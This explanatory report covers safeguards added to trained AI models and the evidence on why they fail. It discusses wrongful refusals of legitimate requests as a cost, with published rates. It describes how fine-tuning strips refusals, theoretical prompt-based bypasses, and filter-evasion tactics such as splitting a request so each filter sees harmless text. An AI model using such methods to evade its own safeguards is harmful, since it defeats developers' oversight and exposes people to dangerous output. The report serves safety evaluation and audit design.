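# Why safeguards added to finished AI models can fail, and how outsiders could check them

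## What are after-the-event safeguards, and what would it take to assure them?

A safeguard on an AI model is a measure meant to keep the model from producing harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or a faked nude photograph of a real person, or to limit the damage when it does. Developers add most safeguards after training the model, and some only after people have reported harm. Safeguards added this late are after-the-event safeguards.

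These safeguards work much of the time, but they fail often enough to worry the people who study them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, concludes that developers still cannot fully stop their systems from doing even plainly harmful things, such as giving users instructions for crimes. A bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is an input or procedure that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

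### How developers build and release a model

Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the main stage, they run this material through a neural network, a mesh of simple processing units whose connections carry adjustable numbers called weights. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. After weeks or months of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developer has a base model, which is a very large set of weights that encodes a broad range of knowledge, including harmful knowledge.

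Post-training comes next. Developers train the base model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. They then turn the model into a product by combining it with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such software. Most leading developers run the system on their own servers and keep monitoring and updating it after release. Some instead release open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

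Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while updating a finished one does not require repeating pre-training. If a problem turns up in a released model, adding a filter is far cheaper and quicker than building a new model, which probably explains much of why safeguards are added late.

### Where the safeguards attach

Refusal training happens during post-training and changes the model's weights. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing and penalise it for complying, until it is likely to refuse such requests. In adversarial training, they also attack their own model and train it to refuse the attacks that succeed. This method needs specific examples of failure, so developers train against each new bypass after it appears, and attackers then look for another.

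Hidden instructions do not change the model's weights. With each request, the product sends the model text written by the developer, which the user normally cannot see, containing rules such as "do not undress people in photographs". The model processes this text as additional input, along with whatever the user has typed.

A filter is a separate program that blocks harmful requests or outputs. It is often a classifier, a model trained only to sort items into categories. An input filter checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the response before it reaches the user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filters are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

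Monitoring covers a longer stretch of time. A question about one step of a harmful task can look innocent, but fifty related questions from the same account may not. Developers therefore keep logs, search them for patterns and close abusive users' accounts. Some misuse is hard to spot in any log, and closing an account does nothing about output that has already left the system. Watermarks, which are faint patterns in generated text or images, help investigators trace that output later.

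| Safeguard | What it acts on | Added after main training? | In force on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation (removing harmful material before training) | Training data | No | Yes |
| Refusal training and adversarial training | Weights | Yes | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Unlearning (further training to suppress one capability) | Weights | Yes | Yes, until someone trains the capability back |
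| Hidden instructions | The input to each request | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Filters | Requests and outputs | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Logs and accounts | Yes | No |

The last column matters for open-weight models. A developer applies its filters and bans on its own servers, so they don't affect a person who runs a downloaded copy at home. Nobody can recall that copy.

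Developers who run a product on their own servers are usually advised to use several safeguards together, an approach called defence-in-depth. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) arranges these safeguards in three layers: training, the deployed product, and monitoring after deployment. If each layer missed one harmful request in ten, independently of the others, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But the failures may not be independent, because a request in an obscure language may confuse the refusal training and the filter for the same reason.

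### Two meanings of "after the event"

The "event" in "after-the-event safeguards" can be the end of training or the occurrence of harm. A safeguard comes *after training* if the developer adds it to a model whose main training is over, and *after harm* if the developer adds it because somebody has reported damage. An output filter that a developer builds and tests before launch comes after training and before any harm. If the developer adds the same filter a week after newspapers report abuse, it comes after both. A safeguard can also come after harm but before training, since a developer who learns of harm from one model may remove the responsible material from its successor's training data.

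People who complain about after-the-event safeguards may have either sense in mind. The technical complaint is that the harmful capability is still in the weights, so someone may find a way to bypass the protection. This applies to a filter no matter how early the developer switched it on. The other complaint is about timing and responsibility. It would hold even if the late safeguard worked perfectly, because the people it should have protected have already been hurt.

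People used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised deepfakes (realistic fakes of identifiable people). In June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said the measures Musk's companies took "should've been put in place at the outset, not after the fact", as quoted in BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. According to the companies, Grok already had safeguards, and users had got round them.

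### From an assertion to assurance

Assurance is evidence and argument good enough to justify confidence in a stated claim about a system. The idea comes from engineering, where the claim includes a number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will not show a certain harmful behaviour, or will show it very rarely, meaning something like no more than once in a million demands (occasions on which the system has to respond). They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable but deny that it amounts to assurance, because it reduces failures without justifying an upper limit on how often they occur.

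A developer who claims that "this product will not produce sexual images of real people" will typically point to a policy that forbids such images and to the safeguards that enforce it. These show the developer's effort, but the product can still produce the images. xAI and its sister company X told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they were taking all reasonable steps. In its findings under the country's private-sector privacy law, the Office accepted that the companies now had layered safeguards but found that they had not demonstrated the safeguards' effectiveness (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026).

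A test would be better evidence than an assertion. Suppose testers send the product 1,000 requests for sexual images of real people and get none. The attack success rate, the share of test attempts that get harmful output past the safeguards, is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting no harmful output in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, very nearly, *p* = 3/*n*. So 1,000 attempts with no harmful output rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three in a thousand. If a service received a million such requests a day, up to 3,000 images a day would still be consistent with the test result. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million attempts with no harmful output.

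Even that calculation is too favorable to the tester, because it treats the test requests as a random sample of the requests the product will get. People who want the images try wordings until one works, and then they tell others. Adaptive testing, in which the tester studies the safeguard and changes approach in response, is much closer to what these people do, but the attempts are no longer independent random draws, so the formula doesn't apply. An adaptive tester who fails after two weeks has shown that a bypass is hard to find in two weeks with that tester's skills. That is useful to know, but it doesn't give a failure rate. According to the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the pace of development also leaves developers and researchers struggling to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

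The claim would have to be narrower before people could justifiably believe it. It would name the product and version, define a sexual image, explain how the product is supposed to tell a real person from an invented one, and give a rate. It would also specify the opponent, since a person with a week to spare poses a different threat from a casual user. The evidence would need to include adaptive testing by people outside the developer's control, records of what got through in live use, and some account of why the safeguards should catch requests that nobody has tried. A safety case is a structured argument that sets out such evidence and concludes that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

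Explaining why the safeguards should work is the hard part. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the accepted failure rate for high-stakes physical systems controlled by computers is typically below one in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large trained model that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, or guards, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.

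That approach suits hazards that are easy to define. A short conventional program can check that a robot arm stays inside its cage, but not whether a picture is sexual or whether the person in it exists. The guard on an image generator therefore has to be a trained classifier, about as opaque as the model it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty for guards that must perceive the world, and suggest surrounding them with further, simpler guards. For an image generator, the only obvious candidate for the simplest guard is one that refuses to edit any photograph of a person.

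### Failing to block and blocking wrongly

A product that refused all photographs of people would satisfy the claim, but it would be useless to someone who wants to remove red eyes from a wedding picture. A safeguard can let harmful output through (a failure to block) or stop a legitimate request (a wrongful block). A classifier usually gives each item a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which blocking begins. Lowering the threshold reduces failures to block but increases wrongful blocks.

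Because harmful requests are usually a small minority, even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and the filter stops 95% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer who publishes only the 95% figure leaves out these wrongful blocks, which are most of what users will notice.

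Some requests have no correct label. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans against biological attack. The same answer could help a student, an official or an attacker. Bans based on monitoring can also shut out researchers who are testing the product to make it safer.

### Who asks developers to open up

Anyone with an account can try to get a forbidden image out of a public product. Most of the other evidence is in the developer's hands, and how much an outsider can check depends on the access the developer grants. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds, of which three matter most:

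- Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a system and read its outputs, and nothing else.
- White-box access lets an outsider inspect and alter the model's weights and internal computations.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as source code, training data, internal test results and staff.

Casper and colleagues point out that an outsider with only black-box access cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. When a request fails, a tester may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

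Academics differ on how much access auditors should get. Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access wherever the stakes call for close scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes a more modest minimum of black-box access for any audit, because that access yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined. The two positions are compatible, since the minimum for every audit may not be enough for a demanding one.

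Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research, go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They propose independent audits, in which a body the developer does not control examines the developer's claims against a stated standard. Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff, under terms that protect trade secrets. They do not think publication could replace these audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the product changes. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, written for *Scientific American*, Krywko raises the related concern that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating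 them. Independent audits do not make a developer's own tests redundant. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, presents in-house and third-party testing as complementary, with outsiders supplying independence and a wider range of expertise.

Regulators tend to start from a particular harm and ask for proof that it has stopped. In the Grok case, xAI and X committed to quarterly reports and independent third-party audits with evidence that the safeguards work, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

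The newest request is for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a period with access to its internal systems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, said they would welcome third-party evaluators into their companies. Within days, a letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton set out the conditions the two companies should meet first (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026).

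## Why can a model trained to refuse still produce harmful output?

Refusal training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but the knowledge needed to write one stays in the weights. The training turns away most people who ask plainly. It can still fail because its examples cannot cover every request, because developers cannot make a product refuse too much without making it useless, and because a fairly small change to the weights can undo it.

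### What refusal training changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually one of the most likely. Right after pre-training, the most likely continuation of a question about making a poison may well be an answer, because questions on the internet are often followed by answers.

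Refusal training pairs each harmful request with an intended refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". For each pair, an algorithm measures how likely the model is to give that refusal and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make it more likely. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so the combined probability of the other replies, including the harmful ones, falls. After many such adjustments, the model refuses these requests and may also refuse similar ones.

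Refusal training can use a small number of examples. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, paired 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation. It added 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, since a model trained only on refusals would probably start refusing everything. Commercial developers presumably use far more examples, and they also reward good replies, but the principle is the same.

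This procedure doesn't delete what the model learned about poisons. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes refusal training as a routing problem: pre-training builds internal representations of harmful material, and refusal training then connects them to a refusal instead of an answer. On this account, the model still recognises the request and has the means to answer it.

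### Requests unlike the training examples

A developer cannot write a refusal for every wording, language and setting of a harmful request, so most refusals in live use depend on the model generalising from similar examples. The 80 training examples in *Before Retrieval Begins*, for instance, contained no tool use. A developer who trains refusals on plain conversation has to hope that they carry over when the model can also fetch web pages.

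They carry over only in part. The same researchers tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with a tool available. Depending on the model, 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests led to a tool call instead of a refusal, and 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses after such a call were harmful. The overall share of harmful responses is therefore between about 8% and 34%, based on multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest. All three models date from 2025, and none was its developer's most capable, so today's leading models may well do better.

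Language seems to have become less of a problem, at least for the languages that developers test. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview, refusals differed very little across seven languages. But the seven were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which all have at least tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text to train on. The result is little evidence of how the model behaves in languages with much less training text, such as Wolof or Quechua.

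A model can also refuse less reliably on some subjects than on others. Anthropic added an illegal drugs category in that round of tests, and Mythos Preview gave harmful responses to more than a quarter of the requests in it. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 did so for fewer than 5%. Mythos Preview still scored 97.84% across all categories, so a reader who saw only the average would have missed this weakness.

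### Could more training close every gap?

A developer who finds a gap in a model's refusals can train the model to close it, then move to the next. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, this can never be enough. Their experiments used Llama models that are now several generations old, but the theorem does not depend on a particular model.

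They treat a model as a mixture of two components, each of which assigns probabilities to texts. One is well behaved (P₊) and the other badly behaved (P₋):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved component before anyone has typed a prompt. Successful refusal training makes α very small. A prompt changes the weights of the two components, however, because the model's next sentence depends on which component was likelier to have produced the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the badly behaved component after a prompt *s* are

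[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)]

Suppose that each sentence of the prompt is, on a suitable average, e^β times as likely under the badly behaved component as under the other. Then *n* sentences multiply the odds by e^(βn). This grows so fast that it overtakes any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues show that there is always a prompt of about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model behaves almost as badly as its bad component, where ε is how close "almost" has to be.

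Because of the logarithm, making the bad component much rarer lengthens the attack only a little. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, the main term, (1/β) log 1/α, is about four sentences. If the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs fewer than two more. In their experiment with the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, the estimate was about three sentences, and the model switched to the unwanted behaviour at roughly that length. The behaviours they tested were traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from helping with weapons.

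The theorem is weaker than its common summary, that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be brought out. Language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so almost any behaviour meets that condition, and the theorem depends on its other assumptions. The bad component must stay distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes, and it must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. Whether real models contain such a component is an open question. Wolf and colleagues found that internal representations of good and bad behaviour cluster separately, which gives their theory some support, but they could not extract the components themselves and had to use specially trained stand-ins.

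The theorem has other limits. It covers models whose weights stay fixed and whose internal computations nobody adjusts during use. It scores behaviour one sentence at a time, whereas useful instructions for a serious crime may run to pages. It proves that a suitable prompt exists and gives a maximum for the length required, but it doesn't show that a person with an ordinary account will find one. A prompt also can't bring out facts the model never learned. Wolf and colleagues extended the result to models with hidden instructions, which only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. They didn't extend it to systems in which a separate filter blocks the output.

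Training a model on human preferences may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. The researchers offered this as a conjecture, based on their finding that β was about five times larger in the model trained this way than in the base model.

### Refusal against helpfulness

Developers could lower α further by training the model to refuse anything doubtful, but they hold back because it would then refuse many harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that refusal training causes some of these refusals by teaching the model to react to cues in the wording of requests, including cues that are harmless in themselves. If many of the harmful requests used in training mentioned chemicals, for example, the model might refuse a question about cleaning an oven.

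Anthropic's results show the trade-off in both directions. In its tests of coding requests related to hacking, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. Wrongful refusals fell from 0.71% for Opus 4.6 to 0.06% for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*. But harmful responses to harmful requests roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%, almost entirely because of the drug questions.

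Better training can reduce both harmful responses and wrongful refusals despite the trade-off between them, perhaps because the model relies less on surface cues. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while wrongly refusing fewer legitimate requests than almost any other recent model.

Developers commonly penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its starting point, which protects its other abilities. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the most reward that training can gain for a given amount of drift. The simple method of generating several answers and keeping the best already came close to that limit. But the reward comes from a scoring model, so a high score does not show that the trained model will withstand an attacker.

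Test designers now measure both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,000 prompts on weapons, terrorism and crime, experts paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one. The score in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives the first more weight.

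### How further training weakens refusals

Companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material, such as medical questions or computer code. By 2023 researchers had noticed that this could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new examples were harmless. In 2026 Guo and colleagues measured the effect on two open-weight models of modest size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They fine-tuned each model on ordinary instructions and answers containing no harmful content and no refusals, then gave it a standard set of harmful requests. Another AI model judged whether the answers were harmful.

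The experiments used both full training, which adjusts every weight, and LoRA, a lighter method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional numbers. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model and kind of training | Harmful answers before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 | MMLU score before, and after 5,000 |
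|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6%, 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6%, 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3%, 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3%, 71.7% |

The jump from 6.2% to 75.4% is large, but full training also damaged Llama's general knowledge. Its MMLU score fell to 55.0% after 100 examples and was close to guessing after 5,000. A company would notice the damage and would not release the model. The LoRA result for Llama after 5,000 examples is more worrying. The model answered 44.8% of the harmful requests but kept nearly all its general knowledge, so it would have seemed normal in most tests. Qwen barely changed under the same treatment, so a single figure can't describe fine-tuning in general.

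More refusal training beforehand did not solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained other copies of Llama on about 10,000 extra refusal examples, which reduced the share of harmful answers to 0%. Full training on 100 harmless examples then raised that share to 59.6%. With only 256 extra refusal examples, the same training raised it from 0% to 85.7%, higher than for the model given no extra refusal examples.

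A company's choice of harmless examples affects how often the model gives harmful answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work reporting this, and Guo and colleagues tested it by choosing the 100 examples that, by one measure, conflicted least with safety. The share of harmful answers still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% when the examples were chosen at random.

The new examples taught the models nothing harmful, so whatever the models drew on for the harmful answers must already have been in their weights. The models could also still recognise a harmful request. After training on 100 harmless examples, just ten refusal examples brought harmful answers back to 0%. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without retraining, cut harmful answers in one version of Llama from 59.6% to 2.1%, even though a fixed phrase cannot teach a model which requests are dangerous.

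Guo and colleagues found that the model's internal signal favouring refusal was still there after the harmless training, but the signal favouring compliance had grown and now exceeded it. Copying the final layer's activity from the intact model into the weakened one restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal. They call this safeguard shallow because the decision to refuse depends heavily on the last part of the computation, which a little further training can disturb.

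Other studies have found much the same thing. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems with LoRA weakened refusals substantially, though less than training on harmful material did. The paper's protective method preserved more of the refusals. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that harmless training also suppressed refusal in models that take spoken input, even though the models could still detect harm. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models, and Guo and colleagues say they do not know whether the largest ones are as fragile.

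The results of a developer's safety tests apply only to the version tested, not to a model that a customer has trained further. That training can accidentally damage the model's safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such damage can go unnoticed because standard evaluations often fail to flag it.

### When someone removes the refusals on purpose

If harmless training can weaken a model's refusals by accident, someone who has the weights should be able to remove those refusals easily on purpose. The Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested this in May 2026, and The Irish Times also published the results as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, using freely available software and no specialist hardware. The altered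 model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading a toxic gas indoors, wrote code to steal credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

The article does not report how many prompts were tried, how often they succeeded, or whether any expert checked that the dangerous answers were correct. It shows that the refusals can be removed quickly, but not how much a criminal would gain. The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed Gemma 4's refusals within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an obvious interest in reporting large ones.

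Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it tests its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses what its open models can do before releasing them and withholds any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient protection. Both accounts are about decisions before release, which is reasonable because neither company can do much afterwards.

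A developer can fix a fault in a model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version with their next request. A downloaded model is a file on somebody else's computer and runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot alter it or switch it off. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want harmful output have no reason to install it. If a website deletes its copy of the file, all the other copies remain. Özcan and colleagues add that licence terms are hard to enforce, and mention reports that Chinese military users had adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

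The harm from removing a model's refusals depends on what the model knows and can do. A weak model will then answer everything, but it will still be weak. But according to The Irish Times, open systems have historically caught up with leading closed ones within six to twelve months, so an open model without refusals may soon match today's best closed models.

Some independent testers now account for this. Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without filters, because a determined user would do the same, and tests closed models through their developers' own services. Open-weight models fared worst in an independent tracker of how AI models behave as autonomous agents (Whitehead, 2026, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

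### How much have newer models improved?

Much of this evidence concerns small or old models, and the leading ones refuse plain requests far more reliably. When Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of single requests that broke its rules, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, which cut failures by more than half. Opus 4.6 later scored 99.27%, though Anthropic changes its tests between models, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab lists its *HarmBench* test, which put 400 harmful requests directly to 81 models, as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

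These tests mostly measure what happens when someone asks openly and stops after a refusal. If a model failed on 1.24% of attempts and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 71% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Real attempts aren't independent, but a determined person will also vary the wording.

Refusal rates against deliberate bypass attempts are lower and have risen faster. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, refuses 91.5% of hacking requests in bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques and says that it also retests the model against bypasses found in earlier rounds. The company chose the attacks and graded the results itself.

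An outside test in July 2026 found large differences between developers. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It was looking for universal bypasses, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* defines as those that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its standard modest and says a secure model should pass it easily, so a more skilled attacker might still find a universal bypass for those two models.

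GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's bypass tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal bypass for it in any subject, including hacking. These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks were different. But OpenAI had also strengthened the filters around GPT-5.6, and these probably did more than the model's own refusals to block FAR.AI's attacks.

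## How well do filters around a model hold up?

Good filters make a bypass slow and expensive to find. In one recent trial, paid testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a system built by Anthropic and found one serious vulnerability. But skilled attackers have got past every generation of filters so far, and there are theoretical reasons to expect they always will. Filters also block harmless requests, which limits how strict a developer can make them.

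### How the layers work together

An input filter can stop a request before the model starts answering, while an output filter has to check the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter that estimates after every token how likely the finished text is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. Monitoring can connect requests that a filter checked separately, but by then the user has the answers.

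Sharma and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured what each layer adds by testing several versions of their system on a sample of prompts that testers had written to attack it. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. This figure is probably low because testers had reworded many requests until they were barely harmful. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%. Adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%.

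The output filter therefore stopped three quarters of what still got through. A second filter helps less if it misses the same requests as the first. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if the second filter misses half of the requests that the first one missed, 5% do. In the second case, a developer who tested the filters separately and multiplied their miss rates would underestimate the share getting past both by a factor of five.

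Filters from one developer, trained on similar examples, are likely to share weaknesses. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, argues that checkers trained inside one company miss the same attacks and fail together. He is promoting his own open alternative, but Anthropic's research partly supports him. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two filter models with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The larger filter's scores agreed more closely with the other filter's than with the probe's. Pairing the larger filter with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing the two filters, although a probe takes almost no computation to run. All three were trained on the same kind of examples, so the gain probably came from giving the probe different evidence.

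Attackers deliberately look for shared weaknesses. In Anthropic's 2025 design, the input filter read only the request and the output filter read only the answer. Testers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless alone, for instance by getting the model to answer in disguised terms that only someone who had read the question would understand. Anthropic then replaced the input filter with an exchange filter, which reads the answer together with the request.

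### Why most alarms are false

The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of a filter's flags that are false alarms. In the first section's example, one request in a thousand was harmful. Suppose instead that only 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about 2% of its flags are right. Catching the one remaining harmful request would hardly change that percentage. For half the flags to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent request in 10,000, a fiftieth of the rate assumed here.

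These errors push developers towards looser settings. Thousands of people notice when the product refuses them for no reason, and some complain or move to a competitor. Usually nobody complains about the one harmful request that got through. Employees who review the flags see about fifty innocent requests for every harmful one, and may start to assume that the next is innocent too. Pressure to tighten the settings tends to come in bursts, after a scandal.

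Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a powerful general-purpose model, in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the filter and retrained it, rather than just making the existing filter more lenient. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests and research requests with both good and bad uses, but the announcement quantifies only the drop in blocked requests.

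Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it instead. Developers can also use two filters in sequence. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5% of it to a more accurate filter, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic. Out of a million requests, about 55,000 would get a second check and 500 would be refused. The probe can be oversensitive because most of its false alarms use only some extra computing time.

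### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best published evidence for filters comes from two Anthropic studies of what the company calls Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, explaining school chemistry is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises them, and the developers train the filters on the results. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the list and generate new examples.

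The filters mainly target universal bypasses, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers at many steps. In a simple calculation by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and real attackers can ask again or look elsewhere.

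For the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass. An estimated 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of their 113 reports contained sufficient answers to all ten questions, though nine contained more than six. When answers had to be fully detailed, no report contained more than five. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error released up to 128 more tokens after the filter had correctly flagged the answer.

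The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of 5,681 bypass attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without filters. No human testers attacked this version. The paper's abstract gives the testing hours and the low refusal rate close together, so readers can easily mistake them for results about one system.

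Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design in their 2026 study, along with three successors. In the table, a serious hole is a bypass that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Test queries | Serious holes | Bypasses that answered all eight questions | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
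|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system's filters need only 3.5% of the computing that the older ones did. Refusals improved less than the paper's headline comparison of 0.05% against 0.38% suggests. On the measure in the table, the older design refused 0.073%, so the final system cut refusals by about a third, but it refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

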